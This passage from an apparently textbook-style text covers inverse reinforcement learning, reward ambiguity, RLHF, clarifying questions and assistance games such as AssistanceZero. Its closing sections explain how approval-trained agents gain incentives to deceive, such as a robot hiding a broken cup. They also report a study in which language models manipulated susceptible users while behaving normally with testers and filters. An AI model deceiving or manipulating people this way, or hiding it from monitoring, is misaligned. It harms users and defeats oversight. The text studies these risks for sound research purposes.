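B comes from A with a potential of 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the sofa, and C comes from A with −200 for the kitchen. The best behaviour stays the same because the additions cancel out. Under B, a trip from the sofa to the kitchen and back earns 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so she gains nothing by walking back and forth. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding rewards based on a potential in this way is the only change that preserves the best behaviour in every environment. Other additions may change it, and Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reinforcement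 learning to such bonuses.

An observer can't tell from her mistakes which of the three rewards is hers either. Under A, B and C alike, she loses 1.9 in reward by leaving the kitchen for a minute and 0.9 by staying on the sofa for an extra minute. Somebody who makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward would therefore make the same mistakes under all three.

### What unlimited data would leave open

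*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much each kind of data can reveal about a reward function, assuming unlimited data and a learner that knows how the data were produced.

| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Perfect behaviour | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best |
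| Behaviour with random mistakes, rarer when costlier | Potentials, and how the reward divides among an action's possible results |
| Noisy comparisons between any two pieces of behaviour | Only rewards for events that can't happen |
| Noise-free comparisons between any two pieces of behaviour | At least the scale, and sometimes everything but the order |

Random mistakes make the data more informative. If she always passed the coffee shop, the robot would learn only that the far shop is worth more to her. If she passes it on 73% of outings, and b is 1, the robot learns that the far shop is worth 1 more to her. But this works only if her mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly. Comparisons also reveal less in practice than in the table because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out, they determine only the differences in value between things people have compared.

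A lamp with a loose contact comes on for half of all presses of its switch. The resident may value light at 1 and darkness at 0, or light at −99 and darkness at 100. A press is worth 0.5 on average either way, so she presses the switch equally often. Once an electrician repairs the contact, a press is worth 1 in the first case and −99 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that rewards that explain the same behaviour can diverge like this wherever the effects of actions change. A reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can take any value for the actions whose effects have changed. The proof assumes that rewards depend on an action's result as well as on the action itself, as people's wants usually do.

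Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the robot only has to find the best behaviour in the same environment, where nearly any of these kinds of data is enough. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning they know of, in which Google Maps estimated travellers' preferences from 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. The ambiguity did little harm because the recommended routes ran through the same kind of road network as the trips.

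### Why simplicity does not separate wants from errors

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, the usual choice is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this doesn't work for inferring what a person wants from her actions. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her biases.

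1. Any reward fits any behaviour. For whatever reward one likes, there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly what she did.
2. The planner and the reward together determine her behaviour. A short description of the pair is therefore also a short description of the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
3. Three absurd pairs are about that simple. In one, she wants nothing and acts by a fixed routine. In another, she is perfectly rational and wants only to do precisely what she does at each moment. In the last, she wants to avoid doing exactly that and always picks the worst option. Each pair consists of her behaviour plus a few lines of code.
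4. If the true pair fits, so does its reverse, in which she wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. Reversing both takes hardly any extra code.
5. The true pair is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to record how and when her choices depart from her wants.

The last step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with the example of anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, change how much that person will pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. But even if the conjecture is wrong, the true pair is only as simple as the absurd ones, so simplicity still can't pick it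 out.

"Simple" here means having a short computer program, and a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the true pair had a very short program. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that any reasonable language can express the operations in steps 3 and 4 briefly.

The reversal in step 4 sounds far-fetched for a whole person, but less so for a single habit. The woman in the first table wants coffee and chooses badly. Reversing her values and her b, then rescaling, gives an ordinary chooser with a b of 1 who prefers tea to coffee by 0.6 and gets 0.2 from each minute of walking. The two women behave identically in every town, whatever the shops sell, but the first would be grateful for a reminder to buy coffee and the second would find it annoying.

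This ambiguity is worse than the one between rewards A, B and C, because observing someone in many different environments may not resolve it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help. Whatever policy the learner then follows, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

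### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

Most methods avoid this problem by assuming a fixed model of how people choose actions, usually one in which they choose the better option most of the time. This model doesn't describe people exactly, so anyone building such a system needs to know how much harm a small error in the model does.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that small errors in a learner's assumptions can make the reward it infers very different from the true one. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the learned reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one, which means that the two are almost unrelated. The same is true if the learner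 is slightly wrong about what actions do. Small differences between a person's actual behaviour and the behaviour that the model expects can also lead to large errors. For example, someone who chooses tea over coffee 51% of the time has a faint preference for tea, and at 49% she has a faint preference for coffee, so a tiny change in behaviour reverses the inferred preference.

Reward C shows how the discount factor can do this. Suppose the resident's true reward is A and her discount factor is 0.89, but the robot assumes 0.9. C then explains everything she does. But with a discount factor of 0.89, leaving the kitchen is best under C, because leaving gives a reward of 200 at once and staying there forever is worth only 21/(1 − 0.89) ≈ 191. A robot that had learned C and was later given her real discount factor would try to keep her on the sofa.

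These results describe the worst case. A sensible learner would choose A over C, and Skalse and Abate agree that excluding strange rewards may avoid some of the trouble, provided that the true reward isn't among those excluded. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also cites evidence that the trouble isn't only theoretical. In experiments by Chan and others (2021), a wrong model of choice led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a better model reduced them. Other work found that a learner can go badly wrong if it is mistaken about which options a person had. A robot that doesn't consider that the resident may think the coffee shop is shut makes this mistake, and would conclude that she dislikes coffee. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, warns that when a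 model leaves out something like a belief, its effects are wrongly attributed to the reward.

An error in b is less dangerous, as long as b is positive. If her true b is 0.5 and the robot assumes 1, it infers rewards half as large as the real ones but ranks them correctly. The wrong b misled the robot in the two-shops calculation, however, because the values of the drinks were fixed in advance, so the robot couldn't infer smaller ones to compensate.

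### What the replies fix

One way to distinguish the explanations is to vary the environment. If somebody tells the resident that the coffee shop is open, or if the two shops swap drinks and she knows it, the explanations predict different behaviour.

| Explanation | Passes near shop now | After hearing it is open | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants tea | 73% | 73% | 1% |
| She prefers coffee and believes the near shop is shut | 73% | 5% | 88% |
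| She wants coffee and enjoys walking | 73% | 73% | over 99% |
| She wants coffee and chooses badly | 73% | 73% | 45% |
| She dislikes tea (−4) more than coffee (−1), enjoys walking (+1 a minute) and tends to pick the worse option (b = −1) | 73% | 73% | 1% |

Her behavior after the swap distinguishes the four original explanations. Skalse and Abate credit Cao and others (2021) with the more general result that combining data from several environments reduces ambiguity about a reward. But the explanation in the last row is the reverse of the one in the first, and the two predict the same actions however the shops change.

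*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who keeps trying options and learning which is best, while an observer sees only her choices. Suppose she fails to notice half of all good cups of coffee but never mistakes a bad cup for a good one. In cafés where 80% and 60% of cups are good, she behaves exactly like an unbiased person in cafés where 40% and 30% are good. The observer cannot tell these two cases apart by watching, however long they watch, though a change in conditions can expose some errors.

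The observer then interferes by making the customer's favourite café serve several bad cups in a row. An unbiased customer gives up on the café, while one with confirmation bias keeps going back because she discounts bad cups more heavily the more she trusts the café. The test works only if she already trusts the café enough. It also fails for a customer who fails to notice good cups, because she still recognises bad ones. A robot that could see how good the coffee was would have an easier job than this observer, who cannot. But serving bad coffee to learn how its owner thinks would be odd behaviour for a robot meant to help her.

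Another reply is to model known biases, such as the extra weight people often give to whatever is available immediately. Suppose the resident values coffee at 5 and tea at 12, and divides each value by 1 plus the minutes she has to wait. At home, coffee is one minute away and worth 5/2 = 2.5, while tea is three minutes away and worth 12/4 = 3, so she sets out for tea. At the door of the coffee shop, coffee is worth 5 and tea, now two minutes away, is worth 12/3 = 4, so she goes in. With a constant discount factor, her preference could never switch on the way, so a learner that assumed one would have to treat one of her choices as a mistake. With the right model of the bias, the learner recovers both values. But her behaviour still doesn't settle whether it should help her get the tea she set out for or the coffee she chose at the door.

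If the builder knows where a bias is likely but not what form it takes, the robot can give less weight to the choices it may affect. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes this for language models that learn from people's comparisons of answers, with a lower b wherever bias probably distorts the judgement. This slows the distortion of what the model learns, but a bias that always pushes the same way still dominates the result after enough comparisons. Learning the bias from data is harder. Skalse and Abate report that a 2019 attempt to learn the bias and the reward in separate steps met significant practical difficulties, and learning both at once from the same behaviour is limited by Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

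Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions about what people plausibly value and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must share such assumptions, because they routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree. Assuming that people get what they want more often than chance is enough to rule out the last row of the table. The restaurant test of Gelpí and colleagues also relies on assumptions about what people are like, in the form of 20 everyday explanations written by a language model. When the agent turned away from an open Japanese restaurant, the method assigned a combined 42% probability to the explanations that the agent chooses at random, that its choice depends on its plans, and that it takes whatever is convenient. A wrong assumption can make the robot confidently wrong, and further observation will not correct it.

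A robot can learn from what a person says as well as from what she does. A remark like "I thought it was shut" can settle a question that a year of watching could not. But talking is also behaviour, so the robot still needs a model of how her words relate to her wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions.

### Finding a wrong guess before it matters

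If a wrong reward fits a person's past behaviour, its predictions stay accurate until something changes, so a good fit to past data is little reassurance. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied little, so past data show little about what a cut would do. Economists therefore estimated people's preferences under the high tax and predicted that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. If those estimates were wrong in a way that the high tax concealed, the error would appear only after the reform.

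A builder can look for such errors in three ways. The most direct is to hold back data from after a change. The builder trains the robot on outings from before the shops swapped drinks, has it predict what happens on later outings, and compares the predictions with what happened. This tests only the kind of change that was held back, so a robot that passes may still fail after a different one, such as the kettle breaking.

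The builder can also keep every reward that fits, rather than just the best one, and compute the best action under each in the new conditions. If the action is the same for all of them, the ambiguity does no harm in those conditions. If the actions differ, comparing them shows which observation would help most. For example, telling the resident that the coffee shop is open tests only her belief, while the swap distinguishes all four original explanations.

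Finally, the builder can refit the reward under slightly different assumptions, such as discount factors of 0.89 and 0.91 instead of 0.9, or with and without the possibility that the resident thinks a shop is shut. If the robot's plan changes from tea to coffee, the plan depended more on the assumption than on the resident's actions.

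## Learning what people want by asking and helping

After a year of watching the resident walk past the coffee shop, the robot still had four possible explanations that called for different drinks. She could probably have told it the right one in a sentence. But people can't always put what they want into words, and answering takes time. So a builder has to decide what the robot should ask, when it should ask, and how it should use the answers.

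### Learning a reward from comparisons

Somebody who can't describe a good backflip, or do one, can still say which of two attempts looked better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this to train agents without giving them a reward function. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. Three processes ran side by side:

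1. The agent practised, and reinforcement learning adjusted its policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. The program took pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and showed them to a person, who picked one, called them equal, or said that they couldn't be compared.
3. A second network, the reward predictor, adjusted its predictions to fit all the answers so far.

The predictor assumes that people choose between clips much as the resident chose between shops. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it predicts for the two clips, then

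P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Training minimises −ln of the probability that the formula gave to each actual answer. If the first clip is worth 1 more than the second, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person will prefer it. If it is worth 10 more, the chance is almost 100%, and one careless answer the other way adds a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the loss from any one answer to about 3.

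| Task | Human answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | As good or better on some games, weaker on others, and no progress past the first level of Qbert |
| Backflip by a simulated one-legged robot | 900 | Learned with under an hour of answering |
| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | about 1,300 | Learned, with lapses when the background changed |

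An answer took three to five seconds on average, so each robot task or Atari game needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The agents practiced in simulation for much longer, playing 4 million frames in the racing game, or about 3,000 for every human answer. The results with real people on the robot tasks come from single runs, and the researchers themselves answered the questions for the backflip and the racing game.

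People had to keep answering questions while the agent learned. When the researchers collected all the answers at the start, the predictor captured only part of the true reward, because its training data did not include the situations that a better policy reaches. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. World models need new data during training for the same reason.

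Choosing good questions proved difficult. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses what a person has already taught the robot to choose the questions. People can't attend to everything at once, so they teach some aspects of a task better than others. The robot estimates which aspects are still unclear and asks for comparisons that target them. In simulation this beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, explaining to people what to look at when answering also helped.

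Language-model developers adopted the method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They first train a model on a large amount of text, then on example replies that people wrote, and finally on people's preferences between replies. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) call this sequence the dominant way to train general AI assistants in *AssistanceZero*. They also point out that the compared conversations usually differ only in the assistant's last message, so the training favours replies that look good on their own. This discourages a model from asking what the user meant, because a question rarely satisfies the user by itself.

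### When a question is worth its cost

The robot's earlier rewards determine exactly when it should ask. Suppose the right drink is worth +1 to the resident, the wrong one −1, and being asked a question −0.2. She wants either tea or coffee and answers truthfully. If the robot's best guess is right with probability p, acting on it is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. Asking first is always worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so asking is better when 2p − 1 is below 0.8, or p is below 0.9.

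| What the robot saw | Best guess | Act now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| She passed the near shop, and usually chooses well (b = 1) | Tea, 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| She passed the near shop, but often chooses almost at random (b = 0.2) | Coffee, 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.80 |

In the first row, the robot should bring tea without asking. In the second, the probability that the person wants tea is only 0.34, so the robot should ask. It should ask whenever the probability of a mistake times the loss from that mistake is greater than the loss from asking. Here the loss from a mistake is 2, the difference in value between the right drink and the wrong one. If the robot is about to throw out a box of papers and the loss from a mistake would be 50, it should ask unless it is more than 99.6% sure.

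Questions are less useful than this when people don't always give the answer or when they can correct a mistake. If 43% of replies leave out the fact the robot needs, asking is worthwhile only when the robot's best guess has a probability below about 0.82. For the second case, suppose the resident can send the wrong drink back and get the right one, for a total loss to her of 0.3. Even in the second row, the expected loss from a mistake is then 0.34 × 0.3 ≈ 0.10, less than the loss from asking, so the robot should bring coffee and see whether she sends it back.

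The value of a question also differs from the information gain that a learner used to choose which blickets to test. If the robot doesn't know which of 16 identical mugs she would pick, asking her gains 4 bits but doesn't raise the expected reward. If one of tea and coffee has probability 0.34, asking which she wants gains only 0.92 bits but raises the expected reward by 0.68, before subtracting the penalty for asking.

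*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language models with a program called REVOIR. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then proposes possible actions and possible questions. For each question, the program simulates the user's reply, updates the weights, and estimates how good the best action would then be. It asks a question only if the expected improvement exceeds a penalty for the question and the answer.

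In a test of planning household tasks to suit a user's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, while a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did around 6% better than an agent that always asked. When users could easily correct an answer to an ambiguous question, REVOIR found that asking first often had no benefit. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt in this way, and they asked less the longer they reasoned. However, language models simulated the users in these experiments, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

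If several people could answer, the robot also has to choose whom to ask. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) treats this choice as part of the same decision, with a penalty for each question.

### Assistance games

The two-drink calculation treats the resident as a source of answers. In practice she also acts, and she can choose her actions to help the robot understand her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a game between a person and a robot. The game has

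- states of the world, with probabilities for how they change after both players act;
- a set of actions for each player;
- a set Θ of possible wishes θ, with a probability for each;
- a reward R(state, her action, its action; θ), which counts equally for both players.

At the start, the person learns the value of θ, while the robot knows only how probable each value is. From then on, each player sees what the other does. Researchers now call this an assistance game.

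The robot in this game always aims to help the person get what she wants, and what it learns about her only changes how it pursues that aim. It doesn't adopt her wishes as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot may learn from someone's behaviour in the morning that she wants coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee for itself.

Uncertainty about θ makes the robot seek information, even without a separate reward for curiosity. If the robot were certain of θ, no answer could change what it did, so asking would take time and effort for no benefit. When it is uncertain, asking is useful if some possible answer would make it act differently. Corrections are useful for the same reason, so the robot has a reason to let the person interrupt it.

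The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot then makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. Making one of each is her best choice for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92.

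Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would misinterpret a person who demonstrates a task to teach a robot, because it assumes that she is doing the best for herself as if nobody were watching. In a simulated navigation task with 500 different sets of preferences, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot learned better from demonstrations chosen to teach it than from demonstrations that simply earned the most reward. It learned best when it assumed the person was fairly, but not perfectly, rational.

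The game is hard to solve exactly because, in the standard solution, a plan has to specify what the person would do under every possible wish. With 5 actions and 10 wishes, that is 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, combinations at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a method that reduces this work by an exponential factor and doesn't require the person to be perfectly rational. But for years researchers solved only games with about ten possible wishes or fewer.

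The solution also assumes that the person and the robot have agreed on their strategies beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality. θ also stays fixed throughout their game. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated game in which the person's preferences can differ from round to round, and proves fundamental limits on how well an assistant can learn in one version of it.

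### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to solve a much larger assistance game. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells with ten block types (counting air as one). Only the person can see the goal, which appears as a transparent outline of the finished house. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each block that either player places or breaks earns +1 if it brings the building closer to the goal and −1 if it takes it further away.

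PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed to train an assistant to help a person build a house. An assistant that is unsure what the person wants places many wrong blocks, and the person's actions also affect the shared reward, so the assistant can hardly tell which of its own actions helped. It mostly learned to build nothing. The best version, which was rewarded only for its own blocks and had other adjustments, built 7% of the house.

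AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. Its network takes in everything that has happened so far and has four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- an estimate of the total future reward;
- for every cell of the grid, a probability for each block type in the finished house;
- a prediction of the person's next action.

The last two outputs let the program plan. It searches possible continuations, predicting the person's moves and scoring every move against the predicted house. Training then adjusts the first output towards the actions that the search favoured, and the others towards what actually happened and what the goal was. With the same simulated person as in the PPO tests, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, and the person placed or broke 158 blocks instead of 200. AssistanceZero did just as well with the search turned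 off after training, so the network had learned most of what the search found.

The assistant needed about 8.2 million simulated steps of practice, so it trained with a simulated person. The researchers tried eight versions of this person. Two played by reinforcement learning, much like the rational agents in many theories of choice. They built far faster than real people and predicted real people's actions badly, and the assistants that trained with them performed worst. The best versions combined a network trained on recordings of real players with a search for good moves. The recordings covered 18 building sessions by five people, so very little of the experience in this method comes from real people.

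Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants the way developers train language models. One learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated sessions, much as a code-completion tool learns from existing programs. The other had further training on recordings of a skilled human assistant. They tested all three assistants with the simulated person they judged best.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the simulated person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
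|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| The same, then imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Then 16 real people each built one house four times, alone and with three different assistants, in varying order. They rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, giving AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a case in which the assistant had built the walls one block too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helped remove the rest. In this game the broken block is evidence about the goal, so nobody had to program the assistant to treat it as a correction.

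This is good evidence that assistance games work beyond toy problems, but Minecraft houses suit the method. A program can measure exactly how far a building is from its goal, and the researchers could learn what people build from a collection of houses. They also didn't compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, because it is hard for a rater to judge whether one step left is more helpful than one step up.

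### Whether language models ask about what matters

Language-model assistants already plan deliveries and staff rotas, and their users often leave out important information. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses 43 planning tasks to test whether a model asks for it. The model receives a request and incomplete records, and an operator knows a few more facts about the day. In one task, the model plans rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1's return deadline is 11:40 in the records, but today it is 10:00.

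The researchers also included facts that sound just as important and make no difference. Vehicle 2 has a new deadline too, but the same plan is best with or without it. To tell the two kinds apart, they compute a regret for each fact:

regret = the smallest, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't).

The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. If the regret is 0, some plan is best either way, so asking about the fact can't help. The rule is similar to the one for tea and coffee, but it is more cautious and doesn't require a probability for each answer.

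The value of a question can depend on what else the agent knows. For an agent that has only the records, not knowing the deadline for vehicle 1 leads to a regret of 0.353, but this falls to 0.007 once the agent knows the other hidden facts. For the limit of 25 minutes per ride, the regret rises from 0 to 0.141. An agent that judges one question at a time, as REVOIR does, could therefore skip the question about the ride limit, even though the answer would matter once the agent knew the other facts.

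Tang and colleagues tested four frontier models. When the first message contained every fact, 5% to 28% of the models' first plans were impossible to carry out, depending on the model. When the models had to ask for the facts, 58% to 98% were impossible. They found out 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the similar facts that didn't, so their questions were only slightly better than chance at finding the relevant facts. The best model's average loss on the first plan rose from 0.03 when it had every fact to 0.60 when it had to ask, so planning was not the main difficulty.

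Models do better at changing a plan once somebody rejects it. When real people played the operator for one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 32.9% of its first plans were impossible, but only 7.6% of its final plans were after up to two revisions. Revising helps little, though, if a driver has already been sent out on the first plan. Models that asked very different questions also ended up with similar final plans after revision, so differences in asking are hard to see from the final plans.

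The test is stricter than an ordinary conversation in that operators answer only questions about specific objects, whereas a real dispatcher would often answer "Is anything different today?" But real people were less forthcoming than simulated ones. After a wrong plan, 43% of the replies from the 19 human participants left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% from an ordinary language model in the same role. Results from simulated users, including REVOIR's, may therefore not carry over to real ones. The operator can send at most 15 messages, so the test also doesn't measure whether an agent would remember next week what somebody told it today.

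*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes poor clarifying questions to the training data, because people who label examples tend to reward fluent questions whether or not the answers would reduce the model's uncertainty about the user's goal. The paper instead scores a question by how much the reply shifts the model's belief towards the user's true goal, which is possible because that goal is known during training.

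### Knowing what someone wants and acting on it

An agent can learn what a person wants with good questions and a good intention model, but whether it uses this knowledge to help her depends on its reward. Agents may also learn what people want without being trained to. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) reports signs that agents learn the preferences of people in their environment as a side effect, and that researchers can extract this knowledge to train a preference predictor with less data.

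An agent trained on approval has a reason to use its knowledge of people to deceive them. Suppose the robot has broken a cup, and the resident rates the robot from 1 to 5 every evening. If it tells her, she gives it a 2. If it hides the pieces, she gives it a 4, or a 1 if she finds them. A robot with a poor model of her picks a hiding place where she finds them 80% of the time. Hiding them then earns 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 on average, so the robot does better to tell her. A robot that knows her habits well picks a place where she finds them only 10% of the time, which earns 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 on average. The better model of her makes the robot less honest, even though she rates it the same way in both cases.

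Laidlaw and colleagues cite research showing that this can happen with language models, because raters sometimes approve of unhelpful replies that fool them. In one 2025 study, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else, so a tester who sampled a few conversations would probably have noticed nothing. Further safety training, or a second model that filtered out bad replies, helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. The study shows that training on approval can produce manipulation, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often deployed assistants manipulate people.

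Laidlaw and colleagues propose scoring the assistant on whether it achieves the person's actual goal, instead of on her approval. In an assistance game for a language model, a program would pick a written task from a large collection and give it to a simulated user, but not to the assistant. After the conversation, another model would read the task and judge whether the assistant had completed it, so fooling the user would not raise the score. For a coding assistant, the goal could be to pass a set of tests, some hidden from the user, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed. In the kitchen, the robot would practise in simulated homes where its score depends on whether the resident knows about the cup. Hiding the pieces would lose points whether or not she found them.

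Nobody had tried this approach with language models when Laidlaw and colleagues proposed it, and it replaces one difficulty with two others. The judge can make mistakes, and the assistant will learn to exploit them, as an agent learns to exploit errors in a learned world model. The assistant also learns to help the simulated users it trained with, whose replies differ from real people's.

Small changes to the reward can also matter. When PPO failed in Minecraft, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant could get more reward by keeping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. Hindering the person, like helping them, would require a good model of them.

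Scoring by the true goal is also harder when the goal can change. If the resident wants tea but coffee is quicker to make, a robot scored on whatever she wants at the time has an incentive to get her used to coffee. Scoring it on what she wanted at the start would remove that incentive, but the robot would then keep bringing tea after she had changed her mind on her own.
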